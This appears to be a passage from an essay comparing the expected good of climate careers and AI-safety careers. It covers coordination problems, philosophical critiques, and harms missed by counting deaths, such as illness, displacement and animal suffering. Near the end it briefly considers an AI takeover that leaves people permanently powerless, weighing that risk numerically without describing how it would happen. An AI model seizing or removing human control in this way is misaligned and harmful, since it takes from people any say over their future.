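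Alexander Dietz raises a different problem, also discussed by Freiman, which is that donors can each make the best choice given what others do and still miss a much better result together. Suppose two donors can each lift one person out of poverty by giving money directly. If both gave to a campaign for freer immigration instead, they would help millions, but a single donation to it would achieve nothing. When both give directly, neither can do more good by switching alone. Freiman's solution is a conditional pledge. In his example, each donor promises $5,000, which the campaign receives only if pledges reach $10 million. Otherwise donors get their money back with a $200 bonus.

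Workers could coordinate in the same way. One climate negotiator who moved to AI might have nobody to work with, but ten who each agreed to move if the other nine did could start an institute on AI treaties. A calculation for one extra worker would miss the value of that move, and also the value of ten organisers staying together to win a climate campaign. Broi advises critics to challenge the movement's methods rather than its basic principles. That is good advice here, because the principles allow for collective action but the usual formula handles it badly.

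Crary argues that better methods would not be enough, because people can recognise injustice only from within a particular history and society. On her view, nobody can judge a social movement by adding up its effects from a neutral standpoint. Anyone who agrees should reject the whole comparison between climate work and AI safety, even when it favours climate work. But a graduate with offers from a climate group and an AI institute still has to choose, and Crary's argument is less useful for making that choice than for showing what is wrong with a ranking.

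Srinivasan also thinks that what people do with their own lives matters apart from the results. Someone should comfort a grieving friend because the friend is in distress, whether or not that person has already done enough good elsewhere. A climate organiser who has spent years with a flooded community may have a similar reason to stay, besides any personal fit they would lose by moving to AI safety.

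### What a count of lives omits

Deaths are only part of the harm in either field. Broome, in *Utilitarianism and Climate Change*, includes the well-being of animals and changes in the number of births in his discussion of what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs. The main omissions favour different careers:

| Omitted from the count | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Illness and injury | Climate work | Heat, hunger and infections harm many more people than they kill |
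| Displacement | Climate work | People lose homes and livelihoods even if they survive |
| Lost homelands and cultures | Either | Warming threatens some, extinction would end all of them |
| Wild species and ecosystems | Probably climate work | Warming damages them, while an AI catastrophe might or might not |
| Farmed animals | Climate work, if their lives are bad | Human extinction would end farming |
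| Loss of control or freedom | AI safety | People could survive an AI takeover and have no say in their future |

A count of deaths can miss a lot of illness. In 2023 there were about 263 million cases of malaria and 597,000 deaths, or 440 cases for every death, though most cases are short. Across all diseases and injuries, ill health accounts for roughly a third of the healthy years people lose, and early death for the rest. If climate change follows that pattern, including illness raises the value of the climate career by about half and cuts the optimistic estimate of AI safety's lead from a factor of 37 to about 24.

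Displacement could matter as much as illness. The World Bank estimated in 2021 that climate change could lead up to 216 million people to move within their own countries by 2050. That is five to nine people for every death expected this century under current policies. If losing a home is a tenth as bad as dying, displacement adds between half and nine tenths to the climate total. Together with illness, it reduces AI safety's lead to between 15 and 18. Counting both doesn't come close to reversing the optimistic result, but it makes climate work more likely to come out ahead under more moderate AI inputs.

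Some losses have no obvious equivalent in deaths. Tuvalu, a Pacific nation of about 10,000 people, signed a treaty in 2023 that lets up to 280 of them move to Australia each year. If the sea made Tuvalu uninhabitable and everyone left in time, a count of lives would show no loss, even though the people of Tuvalu would have lost their country. Human extinction would destroy Tuvalu's culture along with every other, so someone who cares about cultures also has a reason to prevent extinction.

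Animals complicate the comparison most. Farmers raise and slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many in miserable conditions. If those lives are bad enough, preventing human extinction would prolong enormous suffering unless people later treat animals better. A misaligned AI might leave wild animals alone or make the planet uninhabitable for them too. A warmer world would lose many species, but it is unclear whether wild animals would suffer more or less in total.

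On the AI side, the largest harm that a count of lives leaves out is a permanent loss of freedom that people survive, whether to AI itself or to a government that uses AI to control its citizens. A career that lowers the chance of such an outcome by one in a million does more good than the climate career if living that way is at least 2.7% as bad as dying.

Suppose half of Ord's 10% risk from AI is the risk that everyone dies, and the other half is the risk that everyone survives but is permanently powerless. A career that removes a hundred-thousandth of the whole risk then saves 4,150 lives instead of 8,300. If permanent powerlessness is a tenth as bad as death, reducing that risk counts as saving another 415 lives, nearly twice as many as the climate career saves.
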